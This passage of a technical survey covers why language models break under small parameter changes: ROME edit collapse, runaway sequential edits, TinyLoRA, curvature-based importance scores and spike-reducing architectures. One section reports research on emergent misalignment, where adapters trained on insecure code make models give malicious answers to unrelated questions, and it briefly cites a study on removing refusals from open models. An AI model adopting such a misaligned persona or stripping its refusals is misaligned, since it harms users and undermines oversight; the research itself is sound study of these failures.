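In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited each of 21,919 invented facts from a standard dataset into a fresh copy of a model. Most edits did no broad damage. But in each of three models, a few ROME edits raised perplexity above 1,000. In the worst case for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

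The table combines their counts with perplexities from a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same harmful edits with the original code and with a corrected version.

| Model | Edits causing collapse | Perplexity, intact | Worst, original code | Worst, corrected code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
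| GPT-J | 85 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The cause was a discrepancy between ROME's published formula and its code, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found independently. The formula uses the same key throughout. The code used the averaged key $\bar k$ in some places and the key $k^\circ$ of the subject without a prefix in others:

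$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_*-Wk^\circ)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^\circ}$$

The denominator is a kind of squared length when there is a single key, so it is always positive. With two keys, it is a product of two different vectors and can be close to zero if they point in unrelated directions. For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits but 0.04 for those that caused collapse, while the numerators differed only about twofold.

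If the matching keys would have given a denominator of about 9.6, the code made both the update and its disturbance to every token in the text 240 times too large. The edit still succeeded because multiplying the faulty update by $k^\circ$ cancels the denominator as before, so the model returns $v_*$ when the question begins with the subject. Testing only for the new fact would therefore not reveal the error.

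The two keys differ most when the subject is the first token. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject, such as "Minecraft", at the start of the prompt. As with massive activations, the first token can attend only to itself, which gives it an unusual internal vector. A prefix moves the subject to a later position, where its key is ordinary. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid this failure because a start marker precedes every text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too.

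The 21 harmful edits in Llama-2-7B all had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and the follow-up did not explain why. This is likely because Llama-2-7B has a massive activation on the first full stop of a text. Gupta and colleagues' example prefixes all end in a full stop, so adding one would move the massive activation away from the subject and change the subject's key. This may not be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B also has massive activations on some punctuation and did not collapse after the same edits.

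Mixing averaged and unprefixed keys caused the collapse, and using either kind throughout prevents it. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. The model preferred the new fact to the old one for 62.4% of the edits with the original code, which mixed the keys, compared with 97.9% with only averaged keys and 99.9% with only unprefixed keys.

Even with the correction, GPT-2 XL produced the new fact only 5.2% of the time for the edits that had caused collapse. This happened because the edit stored the fact under the subject's ordinary key, while the test question put the subject first. Adding a random prefix to the question raised the success rate to 100%.

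### Thousands of edits in a row

Even correctly calculated edits can add up to a collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced this to a feedback loop. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, the size of the edited matrix after $n$ edits satisfies

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_n^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

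The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix returns longer old values, and the editor starts from these when it searches for new ones. Liu and colleagues found that old and new values both grow with the matrix, but the new ones grow faster. Each edit therefore multiplies $\lVert W\rVert^2$ by a roughly constant factor above 1, so it grows exponentially with the number of edits.

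Their remedy is one line of code that rescales each new value to a length typical of the unedited model, which keeps the matrix from growing without limit. The table shows Llama-3-8B after 20,877 edits made one at a time. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later editor designed to protect existing knowledge.

| Editor | New fact preferred | Same, question reworded | Facts outside the edit kept |
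|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| With rescaled values | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

The rescaled editor keeps working, but the last column still falls by 29 points. Limiting the size of the matrix prevents the runaway growth but not all the damage.

Other editors limit interference in different ways. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) stops the search for each new value early and restricts the growth of the matrix. It reports 10,000 edits without loss on other tasks. *BetaEdit* (2026) reaches the same number by keeping each update from disturbing earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives limits on how fast the matrix can grow. In the worst case, growth is linear for editors that ignore earlier edits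 and at most logarithmic for those that take them into account. It stays bounded for editors that produce the same result as making all the edits at once.

Results for the same editing method vary widely between studies. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit succeeded on 22.3% of question-answering edits after 19,086 edits to Llama-3-8B, while *MEMOIR* (2025) reported only 2% after 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model.

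### Small adapters and broad misalignment

A low-rank update can also leave a model fluent but change how it behaves on nearly any subject. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under a wide range of other training conditions.

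Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how misalignment depends on the size of the update. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They used adapters, which are low-rank updates to a frozen model, on every linear layer. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The counts of trained numbers below are calculated from the model's published dimensions.

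| Adapter rank | Trained numbers | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 67 million | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 268 million | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 537 million | 1.3% | 93% |

All four adapters can alter the same 31 billion weights, about 95% of the model. The adapter with the fewest trained numbers caused the most misalignment. Training all the weights directly led to misalignment in only 0.3% of answers.

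The control paired the same requests with secure code. Over four further runs at rank 32, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with insecure code and 0.1% with secure code. One of the four runs showed no effect, so the result is not fully reliable even within one model.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. Each rank result comes from a single run, though, and other studies find different patterns. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports a peak at intermediate ranks. Training all of a model's weights can also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all of Qwen2.5-32B's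 weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, while good medical advice had almost no effect.

Much smaller adapters are enough for some training data. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-one adapter could misalign Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A rank-one adapter on one of that model's down-projection matrices has 18,944 trained numbers, equal to 0.00013% of the model's parameters, but changes 71 million weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of compliance with harmful requests showed no strong change.

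Rao and colleagues initially found that 40 examples of safe advice could reverse the misalignment. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. Part of what looks like a deep change in behaviour may therefore depend on superficial features of the training data, such as answer length.

The effect also depends on which layer the adapter is in. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* describes training one layer at a time in a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B, at ranks 4 and 32. The effect was large in layers 21 and 41, moderate in layer 31 and nearly absent in layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32, the reverse of Drake and Eberstadt's pattern. All the adapters made the model less coherent, and the one in layer 21 sometimes made it answer ordinary questions with code.

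### How far one direction explains it

A rank-one adapter in a down-projection can write only one direction into the residual stream, so that direction alone may cause the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt looked for a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned answers. Adding this direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the original produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful data cut misalignment from 21% to 10%.

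*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* uses no weight update. Its author optimized one vector to make a model write a single piece of harmful code. Adding this vector to the model's activations also made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways, which may help explain why such effects spread.

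A single direction does not fully explain the misalignment. In the single-layer experiments, a vector extracted from an adapter reproduced only part of the adapter's effect. Matching the adapter's misalignment took a vector so strong that the model became less coherent than with the adapter. Drake and Eberstadt also found that pushing Qwen2.5-32B away from the misaligned direction during full training on bad medical advice increased misalignment from about 19% to 28%, apparently because training fit the harmful data in another way.

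The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the cause of the broad effect as unresolved.

### Thirteen numbers that improve mathematics

An even smaller trained update can improve a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TinyLoRA, a method that can train as few as one number. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), an ordinary rank-one adapter on all of this model's linear layers trains about 2.5 million.

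It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one input direction and writes one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pieces of each matrix and changes how their inputs connect to their outputs:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} c_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the two input directions, those of $U$ are the two output directions, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. The $P_i$ are random two-by-two matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $c_1,\dots,c_u$, which several matrices can share. The model has 196 attention and feed-forward matrices. A total of 13 trained numbers is consistent with $u=1$ and groups of up to 16 matrices sharing one number. In exact arithmetic, adjusting all 196 matrices this way changes about 6.5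 billion weights, 86% of the model, although rounding may leave some unchanged. The 13 numbers take 26 bytes to store, and the directions need no extra storage because they come from the model itself.

Morris and colleagues trained the numbers with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with the correct final answer more likely. The table shows results after training on competition mathematics.

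| Numbers trained | School word problems | Competition problems (MATH500) | Harder competition (AIME 2024) | Average of six tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. The table's first and last rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap. The untrained model's accuracy on the school problems is also uncertain. In a separate experiment that trained only on those problems, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, a gain of 15 points. Measured from the table's baseline, the gain would be less than 4 points.

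The training method made a large difference. With reinforcement learning, training 120 numbers brought the model to 95% on the school problems. When the model instead learned to imitate written solutions, training 120 numbers brought it to only 84%, and training 13 brought it to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation wastes capacity on details of wording, whereas a reward for the correct answer carries less information but nearly all of it is relevant. They tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, while the experiments on super weights used only one.

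Thirteen trained numbers can hardly store much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a better style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed to train about ten times as many numbers to perform as well, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. All the tests were mathematical, so they did not measure whether the update harmed other abilities.

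### Size, reach and direction

All three kinds of update add a few fixed directions to a matrix's output for every token, with a strength that depends on the token. Whether an update does harm depends partly on its size. The faulty and corrected versions of a ROME edit alter the same 45 million entries, and when the keys differ, the two updates differ mainly in that one is hundreds of times larger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering vectors cause the most misalignment at moderate strength. In the single-layer experiments, very strong vectors mostly produced incoherent text, which is closer to collapse than to fluent misbehaviour.

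Training on insecure code misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and training on secure code did not, even though both adapters had the same rank, covered the same matrices and trained for the same number of steps. The difference therefore came from the content of the training data, not the size of the adapter. Other low-rank training has improved models, including the update that raised OLMo-1B's accuracy on science questions and TinyLoRA's training on correct mathematical answers.

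How broadly an update changes a model's behaviour depends on how many tokens activate it. ROME uses $C^{-1}$ to limit how much its edits affect ordinary text, but nothing similar limits how an adapter trained only on code affects other subjects. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trains small adapters and steering vectors to encourage good behaviour. A fixed steering vector can have severe side effects, so the paper also uses a version whose strength varies by token and can drop to zero.

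## Why parameter count predicts damage poorly, and what predicts it better

In a gated feed-forward block like Llama's, multiplying every entry of the up-projection by a number $c$ and dividing every entry of the down-projection by $c$ leaves the output as it was:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{c}W_{\text{down}}\Big)\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\hat h)\odot (c\,W_{\text{up}}\hat h)\big)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\hat h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\hat h)\big)$$

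Doing this in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B alters 2.9 billion parameters, 43% of the model, with no functional change on any text. Zeroing Llama-7B's super weight alters only one of 6.7 billion parameters, but the model collapses.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that each hidden unit can have its own scaling factor. Llama-2-7B therefore has 352,256 factors that can be chosen freely without affecting its predictions. The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains, SiLU does not grow in proportion to its input. SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(2) is 1.76, which is more than twice as much.

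Rotating the residual stream changes even more parameters, nearly all of them, without changing the model's predictions. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, including the embeddings and the output layer, so that all the rotations cancel. RMSNorm still divides by the same number because a rotation preserves a vector's length. The normalization gains would prevent the rotations from cancelling, so *QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to compress models, first folds the gains into the neighbouring matrices.

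Such a rotation can also remove a super weight, much as the rotation that protects against bit flips spreads out an extreme channel. If it spreads the super weight evenly over the 4,096 entries of its column, each entry receives only 1/64 of the original value, and zeroing one of them does correspondingly little damage. How much a single-weight change harms a model therefore depends partly on how the weights store the model's function.

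### The slope and curvature of the loss

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to all the parameters $\theta$. For small changes, the loss $L$ follows

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each parameter, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The formula depends on the size of each change, the slope and curvature where it occurs, and how the changes combine, not directly on how many parameters change. Training drives the average gradient towards zero, so in a trained model the curvature term usually matters more.

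The table compares two parameters at a minimum of the loss: a steep one, $a$ (curvature 1,000), and a flat one, $b$ (curvature 0.0001). The last row replaces $b$ with a million equally flat parameters that do not interact.

| Change | Length of the update | Rise in loss (nats) | Factor for perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 148 |
| $b$ by 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| A million flat parameters by 0.1 each | 100 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

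The million changes together are a thousand times as long as the change to $a$ and do a tenth of the harm.

Parameters can also interact through the off-diagonal entries of $H$. Suppose changing two parameters by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by $500(a+b)^2$ nats. Changing either one alone by 0.1 raises the loss by 5 nats, and changing both by 0.1 raises it by 20. Changing one by 0.1 and the other by −0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Rescaling the up- and down-projections produces this kind of cancellation on a large scale. Changes can also reinforce each other. Removing both of BERT's outlier channels raised the loss by twice the sum of their separate effects.

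### From curvature to KL divergence

For the KL divergence between the original and the altered model, the slope term disappears. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unchanged model sits at a minimum. *OptRot* (2025) and *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025), both about compression, use the resulting approximation:

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)^\top\big]$$

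$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one runs the original model on reference text, samples each next token $y$ from the model's own predictions, and computes the gradient of that token's log-probability. The diagonal entry for a parameter is its squared gradient averaged over the sampled tokens.

*FIMA-Q* (2025) states as a theorem that the Fisher matrix equals the curvature of the ordinary loss if the model's predictions match the true distribution of the text. Real models only come close to meeting this condition. Using the actual next token instead of one sampled from the model's predictions gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix, and *FastKron* (2026) notes that this ties the result more closely to the particular reference text.

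For Llama-2-7B, the full matrix would have about $4.5\times10^{19}$ entries. Practical methods keep only the diagonal or treat each layer separately, which discards many of the interactions. The diagonal also depends on how the model is stored. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* points out that rotating the weights should not make compression harder or easier, but it changes the diagonal approximation's result.

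The diagonal does show a pattern when averaged over whole components. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) estimated the average curvature per parameter in GPT-2 small and in a Llama-type model with 250 million parameters. Embeddings had the lowest curvature, followed by query and key matrices, feed-forward matrices, and then the value and output matrices of attention. Normalization parameters had by far the highest. This order appeared within the first 2% of training and persisted. Curvature showed no clear trend from early to late layers.

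This agrees with the BERT experiments, in which zeroing a few gains and biases did more harm than zeroing far more embedding entries. But an average over 45 million weights hardly predicts the sensitivity of any single weight. Sensitivity varied especially widely within the embeddings, probably because the loss depends much more on the rows of common tokens than on those of rare ones.

### Weight size and gradient

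Rescaling is a simple test of any score meant to predict the harm of removing a weight. Zeroing a weight has the same effect before and after the rescaling, because $c$ times zero is still zero, so a good score should also stay the same. The table applies a factor of $c=10$ to an invented up-projection weight.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight $w$ | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gradient $g$ | 0.02 | 0.002 |
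| Curvature $h$ | 4 | 0.04 |
| Weight times gradient, $wg$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half of curvature times squared weight, $\tfrac12hw^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Size, gradient and curvature each fail the test when used alone. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives that the gradients in the up- and down-projections scale in opposite directions, and concludes that gradient size is not a property of the function. Scores based on relative change pass the test, which is why *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) measures the steepness of the loss using steps proportional to each weight.

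Small weights can often be removed with little damage. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that removed 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights, chosen for their small size, without needing to retrain the model. For Llama-2-7B, that would be at least two billion weights. But large weights don't always matter either, since removing 7,000 of them from Llama-7B did no harm.

The gradient is also an imperfect predictor of damage. At a perfect minimum of the loss, it is zero for every parameter, critical or not. In a real model, the gradient depends on the text used to compute it, and it estimates only the effect of small changes to a parameter. A large gradient on a tiny weight does not mean that removing the weight will do much damage, because setting it to zero barely changes it.

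### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a score that combines size and curvature. They wanted to shrink a network by deleting the weights it needed least. Deleting weight $w_i$ means $\delta_i=-w_i$, so the curvature term gives

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,h_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

where $h_{ii}$ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of $H$. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, that the loss is nearly quadratic as far as zero, and that the effects of several deletions simply add up. One backward pass, about as expensive as computing the gradient, yields all the diagonal entries.

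Their network read handwritten postcode digits with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion did so badly that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted error matched the measured error up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, interactions between parameters became too important to ignore, and the larger remaining weights were too far from zero for a quadratic approximation. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and perform almost as well as before.

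Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had examined. Their score uses its inverse:

$$s_i=\frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

The new score estimates the error that remains after all the other weights have adjusted as well as possible to the deletion. It was tested on a network of nine weights trained to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Deletion by size, by the 1989 score and by the new score each removed a different weight. Only deletion by the new score left a network that could still solve the problem, and further training could not repair the other two.

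The 1989 score applies when one weight changes and all the others stay fixed, as in a memory fault or a zeroing experiment. Only that weight's diagonal entry then enters the formula, so the score is already the complete second-order estimate. Hassibi and Stork's score applies to compression, where the remaining weights can compensate. In the example with $500(a+b)^2$, shifting $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 5 nats if $b$ stays fixed, but doesn't raise it if $b$ can move.

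### Weight times gradient

Datta and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether. They score each weight by

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i=-\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

and call this the weight-adjusted gradient. If every weight grows by a small fraction $\epsilon_i$ of its value, the loss changes by about $-\sum_i\epsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i$. The score thus measures sensitivity to relative change. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a score of −0.01, so enlarging it by 1% raises the loss by 0.0001. The same quantity, with its sign reversed, is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of the weight's size.

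Researchers scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices of three models by multiplying its value by its gradient on the task being tested, then zeroed the weights with the lowest or highest scores. Zeroing about 1,500 weights chosen this way ruined Llama-3.2-3B, while zeroing the same number chosen by size or gradient alone did much less damage. Qwen3-4B could no longer write a function to compute an average deviation after losing 4,000 weights chosen by the product, but it still could after losing 4,000 chosen by size or gradient alone.

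The theory does not fully explain this success. Zeroing a weight means $\epsilon_i=-1$, so the formula predicts that the loss changes by $\mathrm{WAG}_i$. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore lower the loss. Instead, zeroing the weights at either end of the ranking made performance collapse. In one example, zeroing the low-scoring weights did milder damage. The model still wrote fluently but divided $20 among three siblings instead of four.

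A link to the 1989 score may be part of the explanation. On a single example, the squared gradient is the empirical Fisher estimate of the curvature. Putting it in place of $h_{ii}$ gives

$$\tfrac12\,g_i^2\,w_i^2=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{WAG}_i^2$$

so ranking by the absolute value of the product is then the same as ranking by the 1989 score. The match is no longer exact once one averages the gradients over many examples, because positive and negative values cancel before squaring.

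The same algebra explains why gains matter so much. A gain multiplies a whole column of weights in the matrices that follow it, and the chain rule gives

$$g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j}=\sum_i W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

where $g_j$ is now the gain and the sum covers every matrix that receives the normalized vector. The score of one gain before a feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B is exactly the sum of the scores of 22,016 weights. If these mostly have the same sign, the gain is far more sensitive than any of them. If they cancel, it is not. Datta and colleagues did not score gains, so their list of critical parameters may leave out some of the most sensitive ones.

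They also compared several scores by compressing two models to 4 bits, using each score to choose 5% or 10% of the weight groups to keep at 16 bits. The table shows the share of programming problems solved, averaged over two tests and the 5% and 10% settings. The curvature score is Hassibi and Stork's, with the Hessian estimated from each layer's inputs.

| Groups kept at 16 bits | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-12B |
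|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Largest weights | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Highest curvature score | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Highest weight times gradient | 35.2% | 53.3% |
| Both scores combined | 36.1% | 53.6% |

For Llama, size was hardly better than chance, while both other scores helped. The difference between those two scores was smaller than the uncertainty over three runs. For Gemma, no method made much difference.

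### Why a local score can miss a collapse

All these scores describe how the loss behaves very close to the current weights, but zeroing a weight changes it by 100%. Normalization shows how misleading such local scores can be. The table shows what RMSNorm returns, before its gains are applied, as one massive activation shrinks in a vector of 4,096 channels. That activation starts at 2,557 and the other channels are 0.2, roughly the values found in Llama-2-7B.

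| Height of the spike | Spiking channel after RMSNorm | Each other channel |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,557 | 63.999 | 0.005 |
| 1,278.5 | 63.997 | 0.010 |
| 25.57 | 57.2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Halving the spike lowers the normalized channel by 0.004%. Extrapolating from the slope at the spike's full value of 2,557 predicts that removing it completely would lower the channel by 0.0016, but the actual drop is 64, about 40,000 times as much. Including the curvature does not fix the estimate, because the function is almost flat over most of the range and falls steeply near zero. Any local importance score would therefore be low for a weight whose only effect was to create this spike.

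Real super weights may not behave so simply, since restoring the massive activation did not fully repair Llama-7B. But a test by Subramanian and colleagues suggests that local sensitivity is a poor way to find them. They changed weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.0001 and compared the effect on the loss at super weight candidates and at random positions. The median ratio of candidate to random sensitivity was only 1.09, though the mean was 3.39 and one candidate reached 72. They still conclude that super weights are 3 to 72 times as sensitive. Many of the candidates may not have been super weights, since the team's usual method picks them by size.

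The other unknown is how the weights interact. Datta and colleagues zeroed hundreds or thousands of weights together, and their scores add up each weight's separate effect. The result doesn't show whether a few of those weights caused the collapse on their own or whether each was harmless without the others. Zeroing the same weights one at a time, and then in growing groups, would show which.

### Activation spikes and direct measurement

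Searching for activation spikes avoids the local approximation because it measures a weight's current contribution, all of which disappears when the weight is set to zero. It also needs no gradients.

But a large contribution matters only if later layers depend on it. In Gemma-3-12B, setting the massive activations to zero barely affected perplexity. Yet Datta and colleagues broke the same model by zeroing at most two weights per million. Most of those weights were in the last layer, so a search for the spikes that early layers create would miss them.

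The search also depends on how the model stores its weights. Multiplying one hidden unit's row of the up-projection by 0.001 and its column of the down-projection by 1,000 hides the spike at the down-projection's input without changing the model's predictions. A rotation of the residual stream can likewise spread out the spike at the output. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either change, but compression software applies rotations by design.

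Changing parameters and measuring the damage requires no approximation, but searching a whole network this way is slow. Le Cun and colleagues already considered it too laborious for their network of 2,578 parameters. At one second per test, zeroing each weight of Llama-2-7B in turn would take more than 210 years, and testing all pairs would be infeasible. The sensible compromise is to shortlist weights with a quickly computed score and then test each one, as Yu and colleagues did with activation spikes. The shortlist can still miss critical weights, so a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

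The effect of a known change, such as a finished edit or a newly trained adapter, is easy to measure by running the original and changed models on a reference set and computing the KL divergence between their outputs. This works for any number of changed parameters, but it covers only what the reference set contains. A damaged embedding row goes undetected if its token never occurs, and DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts had acceptable perplexity but could not finish a mathematical argument. The reference set therefore needs text that the changed model generates, as well as text for it to predict.

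### Removal, small changes and training

Calling a parameter "important" can mean that removing it does harm, that small changes to it have a large effect, or that training it is useful. These are separate properties. Removing a parameter sets it to zero, whereas sensitivity concerns values close to the current one. Training it is useful only if a better value exists for the new task and the optimizer can reach it.

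A parameter can have one property without the others. Small changes to the spike in the table above have almost no effect, but removing it has a drastic effect. Removing some gains and biases in BERT's normalization layers harms the model, yet training those layers adapts it well. In OLMo, training the weights at the supposed super weight positions ruined the model, while training weights at random positions in the same matrices seemed to help.

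How much a weight changes during training is not a reliable sign of how useful it is either. Subramanian and colleagues trained a low-rank update for OLMo-1B, then froze the 1,000 positions where it had changed the weights most and trained again. Average accuracy over three runs was 62.77% with the freeze and 62.72% without it, so the rest of the update could evidently compensate for the frozen positions.

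Two models with identical predictions can still differ in how well they train. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled the feed-forward blocks of a 48-layer model with 63 million parameters without changing the model's outputs. After 30,000 steps, the rescaled model's perplexity was about 35 points higher with ordinary training than with a method that compensates for the rescaling. The compensating method came close to the 28.48 of a model without rescaling. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

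Sensitivity is more useful for choosing the size of training steps. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle* raised the learning rate for the flatter components, including the embeddings, and left it unchanged for the steep normalization parameters. A 1.1-billion-parameter Llama-type model then trained 1.92 times as fast as with a single well-tuned rate.

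## Architectures that reduce the fragility, and repair after damage

### Training without large spikes

A pre-norm transformer never normalizes its residual stream, so one early block can add a value in the thousands and leave it there for most of the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether models need such values. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-type models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. Three of the designs changed the normalization:

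- Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, so that $h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{Norm}(F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)))$.
- The query-key variant keeps the norm at the output, but replaces the one at the input with norms on the queries and keys only.
- DynamicTanh replaces normalization with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which acts on each channel separately and has a learned $\alpha$.

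| Design | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Older feed-forward block (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Standard, without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Standard, 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

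The three normalization designs removed most or nearly all of the spike without increasing perplexity. The last two rows show that the spike's height also depends on ordinary training settings and is only weakly related to the model's quality. Replacing Llama's gated feed-forward block with an older design barely changed the spike.

Sandwich normalization limits how much a block can add to a channel for a given output gain, because RMSNorm cannot return a value above $\sqrt{d}$ before its gains are applied. In a model with 4,096 channels, this limit is 64, so a block would need an output gain of about 60 to add 3,818 to a channel in one step. Large spikes are still possible, because training could produce such a gain and several blocks could add to the same channel. Gemma 3 also normalizes the output of each block, yet its activations exceed the range of float16, so some of its output gains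 are probably very large. Those gains would be candidates for critical parameters.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of removing refusals from open models, lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as normalizing block outputs. OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs, which makes it similar to the query-key variant. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, but the 13-billion-parameter version lost accuracy when Macocco and colleagues zeroed 24 channels just before its output layer. Evidently, a model family without massive activations can still depend on a few channels.

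### Gated attention

An attention sink lets a head output almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a more direct way to do this. They multiply the output $o_t$ of each head by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's normalized vector:

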